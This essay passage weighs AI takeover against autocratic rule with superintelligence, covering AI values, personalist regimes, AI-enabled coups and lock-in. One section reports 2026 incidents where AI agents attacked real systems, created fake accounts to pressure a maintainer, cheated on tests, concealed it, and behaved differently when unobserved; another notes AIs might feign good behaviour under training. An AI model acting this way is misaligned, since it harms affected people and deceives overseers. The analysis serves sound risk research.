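μ − σ · φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (−2 − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation, while φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The formula gives an average of about −2.4 for the humans who seize power and about −3.6 for the AIs that do. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse on average than the humans who do, even though the AI population as a whole has a better average than the human one.

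Davidson then corrects his own account by noting that bad values are not the main reason an agent would seize power. Any agent that judges actions only by their results has a reason to take over, including a benevolent one that expects to run the world better than we do. Such an agent holds back only if it also accepts correction and respects laws and other people's rights. A takeover is therefore mainly evidence that developers failed to instil this restraint, and less so that they failed to instil kindness. For example, an AI that cared about patients might seize every hospital and laboratory to cure them sooner. If values had no effect on whether an AI seized power, the AIs in the numerical example would keep their average of 1. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since developers who failed at one part of training may well have done badly at the other.

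Davidson expects people who seize absolute power to be disproportionately narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some might also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is much less likely for an AI. But he is describing someone who uses AI to take over. A Chinese leader might instead rise through the party and receive a superintelligence once in office. His character would then depend on the traits the party rewards with promotion, which may differ from those that lead someone to attempt a coup.

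Davidson also gives great weight to competence. A human ruler might make a catastrophic mistake in handling threats, for example, while an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid it. The AI's advantage matters less if the ruler has an obedient superintelligence to advise him and takes its advice.

### Objections to Davidson's argument

Critics doubt that kind behaviour in training reveals kind goals. A sufficiently capable AI would behave well under observation whatever its goals were, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Training would then reward kind and unkind systems alike. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which acts bring the whip, but it does not come to share your desire to live. If the comparison is right, Davidson has put the curve for AIs too close to the saintly end, even before he considers which of them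 would seize power. He expects AIs to pursue goals that humans would recognise because both learn the same broad concepts from the world, but an AI can understand a concept such as kindness without valuing it.

Another objection is that hardly any tyrant wants everyone dead, since he wants people to love or fear him, whereas many goals an AI might have would lead to human extinction as a side effect. This counts in favor of the human ruler even if his character is worse than the AI's. It would count for less if he came to prefer AI courtiers to human ones.

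Davidson himself raises the problem that, as developers run out of internet text, a growing share of training may consist of tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming and games. Such training rewards drives to make minute-by-minute progress and solve hard problems, but it doesn't reward kindness. A little training in kindness at the end might not outweigh this. Davidson thinks the resulting AIs could waste large parts of the future but would probably not be selfish or cruel. He suggests training programming agents in a simulated company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and developers would sometimes grade how well the agents treated these people.

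### How models behaved in 2026

Davidson described the models of early 2025 as humble, co-operative and kind, but tests in 2026 give reason to doubt that this kindness is reliable. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, discovered that AI agents had acted against real people during its hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned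 actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the exercise in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies produced similar results.

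In September Anthropic had reported much the same faults after studying other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. The models tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Less dramatic dishonesty seems to be widespread. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

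Hacking exercises without safeguards are a poor sample of how models usually behave, but they bear on Davidson's argument because an AI that took over the world would also be acting beyond its instructions while nobody could stop it. The misconduct resembles what he feared from automated training, since the models in Anthropic's study kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Anthropic found no evidence that they had other goals, but it was judging its own products. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

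Better training may correct some of this. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which supports Davidson's view that developers can shape an AI's character by choosing what to reward. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave in the real world.

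The models in these reports behaved somewhat like a contractor who knowingly demolishes an occupied building to meet a deadline. No report describes a model that hurt people for its own sake. An AI of that character with lasting power would be more likely than a kind one to cause extinction, but less likely than a vengeful dictator to keep people alive to punish them.

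## One dictator or a ruling party

A superintelligence that obeyed an autocracy might take orders from one person or from a committee, and the two might use it very differently. Political scientists call a regime personalist when one person decides policy and appointments and nobody around him can block his decisions or remove him. Under collective rule, the leader's colleagues can do both. In October 1964, the other Soviet leaders voted Nikita Khrushchev out of office and retired him on a pension. No group in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could have removed him that way.

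A ruler's uniform or party title does not show which kind of regime he runs. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, partly by who controlled the security forces and whether the dictator had jailed or killed other officers. They count Idi Amin's Uganda as personalist, although Amin was a general, because he had shut most of the army out of decisions.

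### How the two kinds of rule differ

Personalist and dominant-party regimes differ most clearly in how they end. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist leaders who lost power were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders. Force brought down more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 per cent of the dominant-party ones. A personalist ruler has good reason to fight to the end because he usually leaves behind no strong party or professional army that could keep a promise of immunity.

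Personalist rulers also tend to be more violent at home. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as a dictator gathers power to himself. But party rule does not make a country free. Dominant-party regimes typically score lower than personalist ones on a common scale of democracy, and the Soviet Union after Stalin had a fairly collective leadership but very little liberty.

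Weeks (2012) found in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that civilian autocracies with powerful elites start no more international conflicts than democracies do. She argues that personalist regimes have no predictable way to restrain a belligerent leader, and that the men who come to lead them are often those most willing to use force.

The economic evidence supports the same conclusion but is less certain. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Output grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. But when they controlled for other differences between countries, only two of their six measures of personalism were clearly linked to slower growth. The measures often classify the same regime differently, and only some of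 them count Mao's China as personalist.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a mathematical model to explain why a dictator with a whole state to advise him would make disastrous mistakes. In the model, competent advisers can tell when the ruler is vulnerable, and therefore when they would benefit from betraying him, while less competent ones can't tell and stay loyal. A ruler who has repressed his opponents expects worse treatment if he falls, so he cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent advisers, who then fail to warn him of his errors. The model shows that a rational ruler could isolate himself in this way, but not how often rulers do.

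### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains what rulers provide by how many people they depend on. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Both are large in a democracy and small in a traditional monarchy, while a dominant-party regime has a large selectorate but a small coalition. A ruler can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards such as cash and well-paid posts. If the coalition is large, each member's share becomes too small to matter, and the ruler does better to provide public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone.

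Suppose a ruler has $100 million. He can share it among his coalition or build clinics that would be worth $1,000 to every citizen. If the coalition has 1,000 members, sharing the money gives each of them $100,000, and they will not thank him for clinics. If it has a million members, they would get $100 each and would prefer the clinics. He gains more support by building them only if

W > C / g,

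where W is the size of the coalition, C the cost of the clinics and g their value to each person. Here the coalition must have more than 100,000 members.

For a coalition of a given size, the ruler can keep more of the money when the selectorate is larger. Suppose the coalition has 1,000 members, and a rival promises $100,000 to each member of his own coalition but will pick those 1,000 people at random from the selectorate after he wins. In a selectorate of a million, a member who defects has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, so the promise is worth $100 to him, and the ruler can keep him loyal for slightly more than that. In a selectorate of 2,000, the same promise is worth $50,000.

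Geddes and colleagues agree that the people a dictator needs are central, but doubt that counting them is enough. A military junta and a strongman may depend on equally small groups, but only the junta's officers can restrain their leader. The evidence on public goods is mixed. Blattman and colleagues found lower school enrolment and higher child mortality in personalist regimes than in other autocracies when they measured personalism by the number of institutions able to veto policy. With their other successful measure, the clearest differences were in private investment and productivity.

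An obedient superintelligence could reduce W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, almost to zero. The ruler would then not need to build clinics to win support, so people would have them only if he wanted them to. But he would not need to bribe generals either, so he would lose the political incentive for corruption as well as the one for public services. Selectorate theory explains what rulers do to stay in power, so it would explain little about the behaviour of a ruler who was sure of staying there.

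### How colleagues lose their power over a leader

Chin, Song and Wright (2022) point out in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that close supporters, rather than protesters, have toppled most dictators. Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain in *How Dictatorships Work* that many officers in military regimes command armed men, so they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them. If their own juniors obey them, they can also promise to support a dictator who consults them. Civilian plotters need armed men too. Those who removed Khrushchev had first won over the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, so he had nobody to call for help.

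If AI systems replaced the soldiers, police and clerks, and obeyed the leader personally, his colleagues would have nobody to win over. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country now needs many willing helpers, and that she expects AI to remove this limit. In one of her examples, a head of state has government and military systems trained to be loyal to him instead of to the law, and can then cancel the next election. A party's general secretary could use the same method to ignore a Politburo vote against him.

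Saddam Hussein tried to achieve something similar with people. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to Chin and colleagues, he created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son, Qusay, and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes. These men expected to lose everything if he fell. They helped him survive the uprisings of the 1990s, and his regime ended only when the United States invaded in 2003. Security forces of this kind are more willing to shoot protesters but can be poor at fighting armies and gathering intelligence, whereas an AI guard could be both loyal and competent.

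In Egorov and Sonin's model, dictators make mistakes because they cannot get loyalty and competence from the same adviser. A dictator with an honest, obedient superintelligence could have both, and such a system might have told Putin how hard the Ukrainians would fight. So the slow growth and failed wars of past personalist regimes may be a poor guide to how one with a superintelligence would perform. The findings on repression probably apply better, because past dictators needed people willing to carry it out, and an obedient AI would always do so.

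A ruling party could become a personal dictatorship without anyone changing its rules. The leader might first use AI to replace his bodyguards and the officials who monitor other officials, citing efficiency or the danger of foreign spies. Each replacement would remove someone who could have refused an order. If his colleagues saw where this was leading, they would have a strong reason to remove him while they still could, and a leader who understood that would have a reason to hurry.

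### Requiring several people's consent

The party could prevent this by building an AI that no single person could command. Engineers might give each of the seven members of the party's top committee a cryptographic key and require five keys for any major order. Members would have to insist on this before the leader had his own AI guard, because after that they would have nothing to bargain with.

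Suppose that a ruling committee of seven needs five votes to act, and that each member would independently approve a particular atrocity with a probability of 30 per cent. A single ruler with the same probability would order it 30 per cent of the time, but the committee would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. If the probability for each member were 80 per cent, the committee would approve it about 85 per cent of the time. The five-vote rule therefore protects against one member's cruelty but not against cruelty that most of the leadership shares. It would also let any three members block a reform.

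An agreement of this kind might hold better than past ones. *How Dictatorships Work* notes that dictatorships have no third party to enforce their political rules, so a strong enough leader can ignore a constitution. A superintelligence could be that third party, and could refuse any order that lacked the fifth key, even if a general tried to persuade it.

But the leader might not need to break the rule. If he chose the committee's members, he could give the keys to loyal friends. He could also threaten the families of other members, unless the AI protected them. The agreement would have to cover appointments, arrests and retraining of the AI as well as orders, and the leader would have to accept these limits while he was still strong enough to refuse them. His colleagues might get such an agreement from a weak or new leader, or from one who feared that a rival would seize the system first.

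### One character or several

Under a single unconstrained ruler, the future would depend heavily on his character. Historical evidence gives this some support. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used the unexpected deaths of leaders to measure how much individual leaders matter. Egorov and Sonin cite Jones and Olken's finding that leaders do the most harm when they are unconstrained autocrats. Geddes and colleagues observe that both the fastest-growing and the worst-managed economies in the world are dictatorships.

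A group might avoid the extremes. On the scale used earlier, where extinction is worth 0, suppose that the future under one ruler is worth 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 and a bell-shaped spread. It then has about a 25 per cent chance of being worse than extinction and about a 16 per cent chance of being worth more than 50. If seven such people shared power and the result reflected the average of their values, the standard deviation would be

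30 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / 7),

where ρ is the correlation between one member's values and another's. If their values are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation falls to about 11. The chance of a future worse than extinction falls to about 4 per cent, while the chance of one worth more than 50 almost disappears. If ρ is 0.8, however, the standard deviation is about 27 and the chance of a future worse than extinction is still 23 per cent.

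Real committees may be closer to the second case, because parties choose members who agree with them and punish those who stop agreeing. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao to criticise the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation that was causing a famine. Mao had him dismissed. Other leaders who shared Peng's doubts joined in condemning him, and the campaign went on, so the committee's decision did not average its members' values.

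The calculation also assumes that one ruler is no worse on average than a committee member. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann give a reason to doubt this in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They argue that the narcissistic, manipulative and sadistic people whom Davidson fears might be common among usurpers, because such people often want power more than others do and will use methods that others reject, which helps them win a violent struggle for it. Their examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

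None of these men took a personality test, and biographers may find sadism in a tyrant because they already know what he did. The argument is still stronger for personal rule than for collective rule, since a cruel man on a committee needs his colleagues' votes. But collective rule does not reliably keep such people out of power. Stalin began as one member of a collective leadership and used his control of appointments to destroy it.

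### The CCP before and after 2018

After Mao died, the CCP tried to prevent any other leader from gaining as much power as he had. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and the party developed informal rules about retirement and collective decisions. These limits constrained some leaders more than others. Party elders forced out two general secretaries in the 1980s, but Deng Xiaoping, who led the elders, was more powerful than either and never held the post himself. The limits worked best in 2012 and 2013, when Hu Jintao handed over all his offices on schedule.

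In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. This mattered less as a legal change than as a sign that nobody at the top could or would stop Xi Jinping from staying on. A Chinese leader's power comes from running the party and the army, and neither post had a formal term limit. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader. Blattman and colleagues group him with Vladimir Putin as a ruler who has systematically removed institutional checks, though they add that Russia's autocracy was never as institutionalised as China's. The change also fits a wider trend towards personalist dictatorships, whose share of the world's dictatorships had nearly doubled to 40 per cent by 2010, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank.

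The main remaining difference between Xi and a ruler with an obedient superintelligence is that Xi still depends on millions of officials and soldiers. If China had built such a system in 2010, several factions would probably have bargained over who could command it. Xi's colleagues now reportedly do not dare to argue with him, so the party would find it harder to insist on dividing control among seven keyholders.

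Some people who want the United States to slow its AI research therefore think Xi's character may matter greatly, because slowing down could leave China in the lead. That would be much less frightening if Xi were fairly decent than if he were a sadist or a reckless ideologue. The evidence about him is thin. In a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2009, a professor who had known him since their late teens described him as exceptionally ambitious and pragmatic, and driven more by self-protection than ideology. This is some evidence that he isn't a reckless ideologue, but it doesn't show much about how he would treat people who could no longer threaten him.

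One reply is that a competent Chinese ruler follows established ideas of good government and keeps his personality out of his decisions. This may describe a leader who rose through a stable system and still needs its support, but it is less convincing for one who, with AI, no longer needs that support. His past conduct is an uncertain guide to how he would act then, because he has always had to consider colleagues, rivals and subordinates. Xi is 73, so the first person to command a Chinese superintelligence may be a successor about whom outsiders know even less.

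## How the outcome depends on which state holds power

Outsiders can only guess at the character of the next Chinese leader, but they know a good deal about the party that will choose him. A state's record is some evidence of what its rulers would do with an obedient superintelligence. The most useful evidence is how fanatical the state's ideology is, how it treats minorities and foreigners, and whether its rulers admit mistakes and care about animals and digital minds.

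Researchers who study ideological fanaticism define it by three traits. Fanatics are certain that one authority, such as a holy book or a party, has the whole truth. They divide humanity into the good and the irredeemably evil, and they accept any violence that serves the cause. Each trait is less dangerous without the others, since someone who hates his enemies but refuses to hurt them does little damage. Rulers who aren't fanatics can also do great harm. Genghis Khan's armies killed enormous numbers of people, yet his empire tolerated many religions. But a conqueror who ruled the world would have nobody left to conquer, while a fanatic with the same power might still believe that many of his subjects deserved to suffer.

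A state's treatment of its minorities matters out of proportion to their numbers. Only about one person in six is a Chinese citizen, so if the CCP ruled the world, most of its subjects would be foreigners. Its record in Tibet and Xinjiang may better predict how it would treat them than its record with the Han Chinese majority. A state's aims abroad matter for a similar reason. Rulers who want only obedience or resources from foreigners might leave them alone once they obeyed or handed over the resources, but rulers who want to convert them would not.

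An honest superintelligence would partly make up for a ruler's lack of openness to evidence, because it would correct his factual errors. It could have told Mao that the harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward were false, but it could not have made him willing to hear that his aims were wrong. A ruler's concern for animals and digital minds also matters, because such beings could vastly outnumber humans in the long run. A ruler who assumed that software cannot suffer might create trillions of miserable digital workers without malice.

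### Five autocracies compared

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) publishes scores from 0 to 1 from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of country experts to rate political systems. The liberal democracy index combines free elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The egalitarian index measures how equally social groups share rights, resources and access to power, and the deliberative index measures how far leaders justify their decisions publicly and consult people who disagree.

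| State, 2025 | Liberal democracy | Egalitarian | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Russia | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Iran | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| North Korea | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

These figures separate autocracies from democracies much better than they distinguish among autocracies. China and North Korea are 0.03 apart on the first index, although daily life in the two countries is very different. On the deliberative index, the margins of error are so wide that only North Korea clearly stands out from the other autocracies. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators advise readers to look at individual components and their uncertainty instead of broad categories.

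The egalitarian index is also a poor guide to how a state treats vulnerable minorities. Iran has the highest score of the five autocracies, but its authorities expelled about 1.8 million Afghan migrants and refugees in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives China 9 points out of 100, Iran 10 and Russia 12. It bases its method largely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so its scores don't measure how a country treats animals or software. Both sets of scores also describe rulers who still have something to fear, so a judgement about what they would do without that fear has to rest mainly on their beliefs and past conduct.

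By that standard, Iran and North Korea look the most dangerous. The researchers on fanaticism name only three current governments as clearly controlled by fanatical ideologies: those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output, so none is likely to build the first superintelligence.

Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, took over after an American and Israeli strike killed his father in February 2026. His written messages have repeated his father's confrontational ideology, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. In *Tehran Games*, the analyst Hamidreza Azizi (2026) describes the rise of hardliners close to him, including Mohsen Rezaei, who has run the national security council since August. In November Rezaei threatened American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf if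 the war resumed. Nothing in this record suggests that a secure Iran would abandon its religious mission, though it might sound less fierce than it does under blockade. In North Korea, one family demands near-worship as well as obedience. A superintelligence could end the country's poverty, but a ruler who wanted worship could also use it to check whether people's devotion was sincere.

Russia is a milder case. Its state propaganda presents a conflict between civilisations and mixes religion with nationalist myth. In polls, approval of Stalin's historical role rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2023. The same researchers do not consider the regime truly fanatical. Its invasion of Ukraine is a worse sign, because it shows a ruler willing to sacrifice hundreds of thousands of lives for territory.

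The rulers of a Gulf monarchy such as the United Arab Emirates have no comparable ambition to convert the world. They give citizens a comfortable life in exchange for political silence. But nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and very few of them can become citizens. If the ruling families came to control the world, how well people lived would depend on whether the rulers treated them as citizens or as foreign labourers. Even being treated as a foreign labourer might be better than living under a ruler who wanted to punish unbelievers.

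### What the CCP might do with the world

China deserves the closest attention because it is the only one of the five with a serious chance of leading in AI. The researchers on fanaticism judge that the CCP long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, which helped lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. The party is also secular, so it has no doctrine of damnation. The researchers still describe the party as authoritarian, hostile to democratic principles and determined to enforce ideological conformity.

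They guess that between 5 and 25 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers, and that most of the rest are careerists. A 2023 Pew Research Center analysis found that 40 per cent of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. But a handful of leaders would command the superintelligence, and they may believe more strongly than the average member. Participants in the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought that Xi sincerely holds some socialist ideals.

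Some people who favour an American lead still expect that most people would live fairly well under the CCP. They judge the future by how well its inhabitants' lives go, and value democracy and human rights only insofar as they improve those lives. They argue that persecuted minorities would make up a tiny share of a population of trillions, because the party would assimilate them or leave them out of its plans to settle space. They also think a party that nobody could overthrow might police speech less, although they admit that secure autocracies have rarely relaxed. They add that central planning might work. Planners have usually failed because they could not gather information scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, but a superintelligence might be able to, and would at least prevent another Great Leap Forward.

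The argument about minorities is the weakest of these because it depends only on how many people are persecuted. Persecution is also evidence of how the party treats anyone who does not fit its plans. Digital minds might not fit them either, and they could be the majority. If the party treated them as it has treated the Uyghurs, average welfare could be very low even if every Han Chinese citizen prospered.

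High average welfare would also require the party to share its wealth. One participant in the same online discussion expected the CCP to do this better than the United States, where the rich have taken most of the gains from decades of growth. Another replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality and extreme poverty but also opposes what he calls "welfarism". In recessions his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to helping people buy more, and he tells the young to "eat bitterness", or endure hardship. This would matter less if superintelligence made nearly everything cheap, since even a stingy government could then make everyone comfortable with a tiny fraction of its output. But a ruler who thinks hardship builds character might still withhold comforts he could easily afford.

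The same people who expect comfortable lives also expect the world to lose most of its potential value. They think the best possible future depends on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Over recent centuries, reformers have persuaded others to care about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. A state that punishes unorthodox thinking would make the next such change less likely. Any undiscovered moral truths will probably look strange by the standards of every current ideology, including Xi Jinping Thought. Even if there are none, people who can argue freely are more likely to arrive at values that most of them would endorse.

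The historical part of their case is less convincing. They believe that most moral innovation began in the West and spread to China later, if at all. But the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, and Chinese Buddhists were refusing to eat animals long before Europe had an animal welfare movement. Western philosophers have written a great deal about animals without stopping Western farmers from confining billions of them in factory farms. The CCP's treatment of dissenters is better evidence for their argument than the origins of past moral ideas.

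Some readers replied that free societies also preserve terrible moral ideas. The belief that sinners deserve eternal punishment is more prominent in the West than in officially atheist China, though survey evidence is mixed. One reader, whose family had suffered under the CCP, leaned slightly towards its rule. He also feared that in a liberal future, small groups might set up their own territories or space colonies with vast computing power and whatever laws they liked. A single world government could forbid private torture everywhere, but it could also practise torture on the same scale.

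Another reader thought the future economy might be too complicated for even a superintelligence to plan centrally, in which case the party might have to allow markets and, with them, some independence. The reply was that copies of the same AI, or systems with the same values, would probably run each firm. Such markets would decentralize decisions without producing new ideas about what is worth valuing.

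How bad it would be to lose moral progress depends on one's ethics. On the scale used earlier, where extinction is worth 0 and a democratic future 100, someone who mainly wants people to avoid misery might rate a comfortable CCP-led world at 80. Someone who thinks the best futures would be many times better than a comfortable one might rate the same world at 20.

### What Taiwan can show

Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has a different political system. It scores 93 out of 100 in Freedom House's latest ratings, tied for eighth in the world (Taiwan News, 2026). In 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. People who expect a CCP-led future to lack moral progress cite Taiwan to show that they object to the party, not Chinese culture.

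Taiwan is enough to refute the claim that Chinese culture rules out liberal democracy, but one case can't show how much of the difference between Taiwan and mainland China the CCP caused. Taiwan is small, spent fifty years under Japanese rule and has depended on American protection, and any of these may have influenced its politics. V-Dem's scores for two other societies with a Chinese majority provide some further evidence. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, scores 0.36 on liberal democracy and 0.75 on deliberation. Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a harsh security law in 2020, scores 0.14 and 0.16. Hong Kong's culture cannot have changed much in a few years, so it is good evidence that the regime matters a great deal.

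Taiwan was a one-party dictatorship, under martial law until 1987. Its rulers gave up their monopoly on power partly because they faced growing opposition at home and needed foreign support. The CCP could in principle do the same, which gives some hope for China as it is now. But a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no foreign rivals would face neither pressure.

### Would a democracy's superintelligence stay democratic?

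*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* disputes the assumption behind all these comparisons, that the alternative to an autocrat's artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a democratic one. Its argument is that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can defeat everyone else, and that a superintelligence would end that balance wherever it was built. In its example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to keep it. The superintelligence defeats any troops the president sends to seize the data centres, and the project's head can refuse an order from Congress to hand over control, so democracy would survive only if he allowed it to.

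Amadori and colleagues similarly warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides the political and military authorities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds slower routes to power, such as a leading company using its temporary influence to shape regulation in its own favour or filing patents on an unprecedented scale. Existing systems already show some of these dangers on a smaller scale. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced how six AI systems were built and used in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that governments could use administrative data for political punishment, and that human oversight failed when the people using a system ignored the rules.

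The essay on DARPA describes two ways this outcome might be avoided. AI might improve slowly enough, and spread widely enough, that no new system could overpower all the copies of the one before it. But companies have little reason to share their best systems, and sharing them would make misuse easier. Alternatively, the superintelligence might protect democracy itself and refuse any order to violate people's liberties. It would have to resist later changes to that commitment, so its designers could not correct their mistakes. It might also lock in democracy so firmly that nobody could replace it with something better.

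Several readers thought the essay underestimated American institutions. They said DARPA's staff would probably hand the system to the elected government, and officials would probably step in before the project was finished. They pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to seize power. But Oppenheimer would have needed aircraft and crews under someone else's command to deliver a bomb, whereas a superintelligence could do such work itself. And if the government did step in early, the danger would come from the president instead of a company's managers. A more promising reply is that there may be many superintelligences with different owners, and they could restrain one another. That would also weaken the case against an autocracy's system, because its rivals could restrain it.

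The strongest reply is that a democracy starts with more journalists, judges, legislators and campaigners who could expose or obstruct a seizure of power while it was under way. Elections would also give Americans, unlike China's citizens, a few chances to change course before anything became permanent. These advantages are largest early on, when the AI still needs human help and its owners still need the government's permission.

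American checks have weakened, however. The country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest annual drop in its history. V-Dem's measure of Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third, while the scores for elections held steady. Freedom House records a smaller decline, of 3 points to 81 out of 100. The trend may not continue, since 76 of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005 have kept that rating throughout two decades of global decline, according to its report *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026). But even if American democracy were healthy, the 95 per cent of people who live in other countries would have no vote in it.

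This dispute affects how much a democracy should risk to stay ahead. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence built in a democracy ends in rule by a few, B the value of that outcome and L the value of a future that stays democratic. If the system obeys its builders, the average value of a democratic lead is

D = (1 − q)L + qB.

In the earlier invented example, L is 100 and the autocratic future is worth 20. Suppose that rule by a few Americans would also be worth 20. Then D is 100 if democracy is certain to survive, 60 if it has a 50 per cent chance, and 28 if it has a 10 per cent chance. If a misaligned takeover is worth 0 and the autocracy would certainly keep control of its AI, a democratic lead is better only if the democracy's risk of losing control of its AI is below 1 − 20/D. That limit is 80 per cent in the first case, 67 per cent in the second and 29 per cent in the third. Someone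 who thinks American oligarchs would govern better than the CCP can accept more risk. If the oligarchs' rule were worth 40, the limit in the third case would rise to 57 per cent.

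## How permanent autocratic rule could become

How bad an autocrat's world would be depends heavily on how long it lasted. If the CCP gained control of the world and lost it after eighty years, its rule would be one bad period in a long history, but if nobody could ever end that rule, it would span nearly all of human history.

No autocracy has come close to ruling forever. To do so, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian state would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. The economist Bryan Caplan asked in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), whether the great tyrannies of the twentieth century had to fall or were just unlucky. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the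 Nazis, and Stalin and Mao held power until they died.

### What has ended autocracies

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies. Coups were the most common cause of breakdown, and the natural death of a leader was the least common. Regimes were more likely to break down when they were poor or their economies were growing slowly.

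A ruler's death can change what a regime does without ending it. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought down the regime. Even when a regime survives, its new leader may rule less harshly. Khrushchev kept Stalin's system but released most of its slave labourers, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan therefore regards succession as the great weakness of totalitarian rule.

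A superintelligence might cure ageing, so that an autocrat would not die of old age. It might also copy him. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Stalin might not have been safe among these copies, because he distrusted nearly everyone around him and each copy would have known how he treated his colleagues. An AI aligned only with him would have been a safer guard.

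Such guards would also protect a ruler from coups and revolts, since plotters could not recruit them and they would obey an order to fire on a crowd. MacAskill thinks a ruler could go further and design his subjects. Most future minds will probably be digital, and whoever makes them will choose their preferences. With enough technology, the ruler could choose the preferences of biological children too. These citizens would sincerely support him, so he would not need to watch them.

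Surveillance alone would probably add less to an autocrat's security than people expect. Caplan points out that the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom a camera in every home would not have exposed. Brain scans might expose such people, and so might an AI that could infer a person's doubts from years of conversation.

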